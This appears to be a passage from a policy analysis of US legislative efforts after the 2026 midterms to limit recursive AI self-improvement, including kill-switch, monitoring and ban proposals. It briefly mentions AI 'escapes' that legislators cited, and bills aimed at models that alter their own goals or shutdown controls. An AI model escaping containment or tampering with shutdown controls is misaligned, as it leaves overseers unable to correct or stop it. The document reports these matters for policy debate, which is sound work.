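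The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores in June's Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, but Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, so a lack of outside money doesn't explain his defeat. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a nominee who shared its views.

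In November two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election. Public First described it as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost, including those Public First backed. A swing that elected Democratic senators in Kansas and South Carolina would have beaten many of them whoever paid for the advertisements, so their losses are weak evidence about the effect of the networks' spending. Digital Journal's *Big money flops as Democrats sweep US Congress* (2026) also counted Elon Musk among the election's losers, after donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars with little success.

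The votes on data centres are better evidence of opinion about AI than the candidate races, because party labels weren't on the ballot. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But someone can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence.

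The election may also help regulation by making the industry's money less frightening. Before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics as they faced hostility from both parties. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Members of Congress who fear millions of dollars in hostile advertising now have some reason to worry less, although a few donors could quickly replace that money.

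### Casar's "skinny bill"

On 6 November, three days after the election, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress the day before. Reason reported that Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against RSI in an interview released on 11 November by NPR's podcast *Machine Gods*. He said Congress could not let RSI go "unabated" until "we have better control on the situation". He thought some Republicans might support the bill.

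A skinny bill, in congressional slang, contains only the part of a larger plan that its backers think can pass. The best-known example, the "skinny repeal" of Barack Obama's health law, still failed in the Senate in 2017, by 49 votes to 51.

With "until," Casar was describing a temporary restriction on one way of developing AI, whereas the Act would permanently ban a class of systems. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also endorsed a prohibition with an end condition in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, so Casar has some reason to hope for conservative support. But he would need to say what "better control" means and who decides when it has been achieved. Otherwise the bill could have the same weakness as the companies' voluntary pledges, with the president rather than a company executive deciding when the condition applied.

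He would also have to define RSI, because the Act does not.

### Where would the line go?

AI researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to change in the next model. AI already helps with several of these tasks. The process becomes recursive when the new model does them better and takes on more of the work of building its successor. Few of the tasks are alarming by themselves, so a law would have to specify how much of the work AI may do, or which decisions it may not make.

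A simple formula shows why the limit matters. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work almost instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*).

Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 80% makes it five times as fast, and automating 95% makes it 20 times as fast. Experiments also take computing time, which would reduce these gains, but the last few percentage points would still matter far more than the first few. A law that let companies automate 90% of the work could permit a tenfold acceleration, much more than the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic.

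Measuring the share of research that AI has automated would be difficult. A company whose AI writes 80% of its code has not necessarily automated 80% of its research, because choosing the right experiment may matter more than coding it. One alternative is to count work that no person reviews. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a monitoring bill that would let federal evaluators request such figures and the methods behind them. But companies could evade a legal limit based on review by having staff approve work they had barely read.

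Casar could narrow the bill to companies that train very large models, and to AI that takes research from an idea to a trained successor without human approval at each major stage. That would exempt a coding assistant or a university program that tunes a small model overnight. It would also let companies keep selling today's models, which would address Reason's main complaint about the Act. But a company could comply simply by having a person approve each stage.

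Ro Khanna plans a broader bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would outlaw recursive self-improvement. It would also ban any model that can, without human involvement, change its basic goals or the controls that let people contain it or shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The provision on shutdown controls would be easier to apply than a general ban on self-improvement, because investigators could check whether a model had altered those controls.

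Rules on AI-designed training runs would be harder to enforce than the Act's computing threshold, because inspectors can estimate how much computation a run used but would need a company's internal records to learn whether AI or its employees had designed it. Khanna's bill would put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to the agency. It would also prosecute employees who disabled safeguards or "knowingly" deployed an unauthorised system, which is a fairer standard than recklessness, the one the Act uses. But the bill isn't narrow, since it includes an agency, licences, auditors, compulsory insurance and chip regulation.

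Casar's proposal might pass more easily because it could work without a new department and company charters, which are much of what conservatives dislike about the Act. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies also signed the July petition for tools to pace automated AI development. But the companies would have good reason to fight a halt to automated research, which may be their best way of building stronger models quickly.

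The bill would also face a stronger version of the objection about China, that a Chinese company could use self-improvement to double the speed of its research while American companies continued at their old pace. The company's shortage of chips might prevent this, since research needs computers as well as ideas. Republicans may still want China to take part before they vote to give up the acceleration, but a skinny bill has little room for a treaty.

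### What Republicans have put their names to

House Republicans have joined Democrats on several bills about the most powerful AI. Of the proposals below, only Khanna's would ban AI self-improvement, and it has no announced Republican partner.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a way to shut down the most powerful systems |
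| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, August 2026 | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | Track how much AI research AI can do |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned in September 2026 | Khanna (D) | Ban self-improving AI until an agency approves it |
| SAFE AI Act, outlined in November 2026 | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Require safety plans and incident reports |
| RSI Safety Act, November 2026 | Gottheimer (D), Moran (R) | Give the government information about RSI |

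The monitoring bill would place the least burden on companies. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, track how well AI can do AI research. The Republican sponsor, Rep. Pat Harrigan, emphasised that it creates no new mandates and keeps companies' participation voluntary, according to his office.

Gottheimer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the RSI Safety Act on 24 November, less than three weeks after Casar's post. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, they promised to give the government "needed answers" on RSI, so the bill sounds like a disclosure law rather than the ban Casar wants.

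Moran's work with Ted Lieu is more encouraging for Casar. Their kill-switch bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Moran is evidently willing to let the government stop a dangerous system, but stopping a research method at every company before anyone has identified a dangerous system goes considerably further.

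The SAFE AI Act may be the most promising of these for the next Congress. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published its outline on 19 November. They want compulsory safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy also wanted to leave room for state laws. Leaving that room would avoid the bargain over state powers that has divided Congress, though it might lose Republicans who want one national standard.

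### How much credit does the Act deserve?

A bill that never becomes law can still prompt other legislators to act, but much of the related activity in Congress came before Sanders and Casar announced the Act. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, and the monitoring bill followed in August. Gottheimer endorsed the employees' petition on 4 August, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He was reacting to the same escapes that Sanders and Casar later cited. Jacobs and Beyer also pointed to AI incidents in November, and their joint announcement doesn't mention Sanders, Casar or the Act.

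Khanna's bill shows the strongest signs of a connection to the Act. An earlier report of his plans mentioned no ban, but the summary he gave CNBC five days after the Act's text came out included one. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the ban as temporary. Like Sanders and Casar, he combined it with a new agency, criminal penalties, export controls and international agreements. Khanna credited conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Act may have encouraged him to go further, but those groups could have led him to the same policies without it.

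Sanders could also influence people who dislike his proposals. A demanding position can make a milder one look more attractive, which social scientists call the "radical flank effect". *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants faster innovation, offers a hint of this. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less certainty about the resulting acceleration and dangers. It still recommended some preparation, partly because a political backlash might produce "poorly-reasoned policy measures, such as broad bans on new data centers", and it linked to Sanders's March data centre bill. That bill, though not the Act, therefore helped make the case for a policy Sanders would probably consider too weak.

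Concern about automated research has also reached mainstream Democrats. The Center for American Progress, a think tank long close to Democratic leaders, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the threat is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. It wants a special committee of senators and representatives to take up the problem. Such a committee could give Casar's idea the hearing that the Act never had, or it could give cautious members a reason to wait for its report.

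### Will presidential candidates ask for a ban?

Sanders wanted the Act to change what politicians talk about as well as what they vote for. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said on the day its text came out (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). His speech to the Senate on 2 December continued that campaign. Casar has tried to connect extinction to more familiar worries. In an October interview, he named the most pressing risks as "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction" (Wright, 2026, *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*).

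Among Democrats often mentioned as possible candidates for 2028, Khanna has taken the position closest to the Act. Gavin Newsom has moved towards regulation more gradually. As governor of California, he vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety precautions and a shutdown capability for the largest models. A year later he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. His September order to speed up independent oversight continued this move towards regulation, which began well before the Act. Neither he nor Wes Moore, whose plan for Maryland also came out in September, has made a ban on superintelligence the centre of his AI policy.

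Republicans with national ambitions have also found politically safer AI issues. In December 2025 Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed protecting children and personal data and limiting data centres. Like the Democrats who campaigned against data centres in 2026, he could appeal to voters' distrust of the industry without asking them to worry about superintelligence.

Sanders has changed his party's agenda before without changing the law. When he introduced a bill for a single public health insurance system in 2013, no other senator cosponsored it. Sixteen Democrats cosponsored his 2017 version, and four of them, Kamala Harris, Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Kirsten Gillibrand, later ran for president. Congress has still not passed it. If Sanders reintroduces the Act in January, the number of cosponsors will be an early sign of whether support for the ban is growing in the same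 way.
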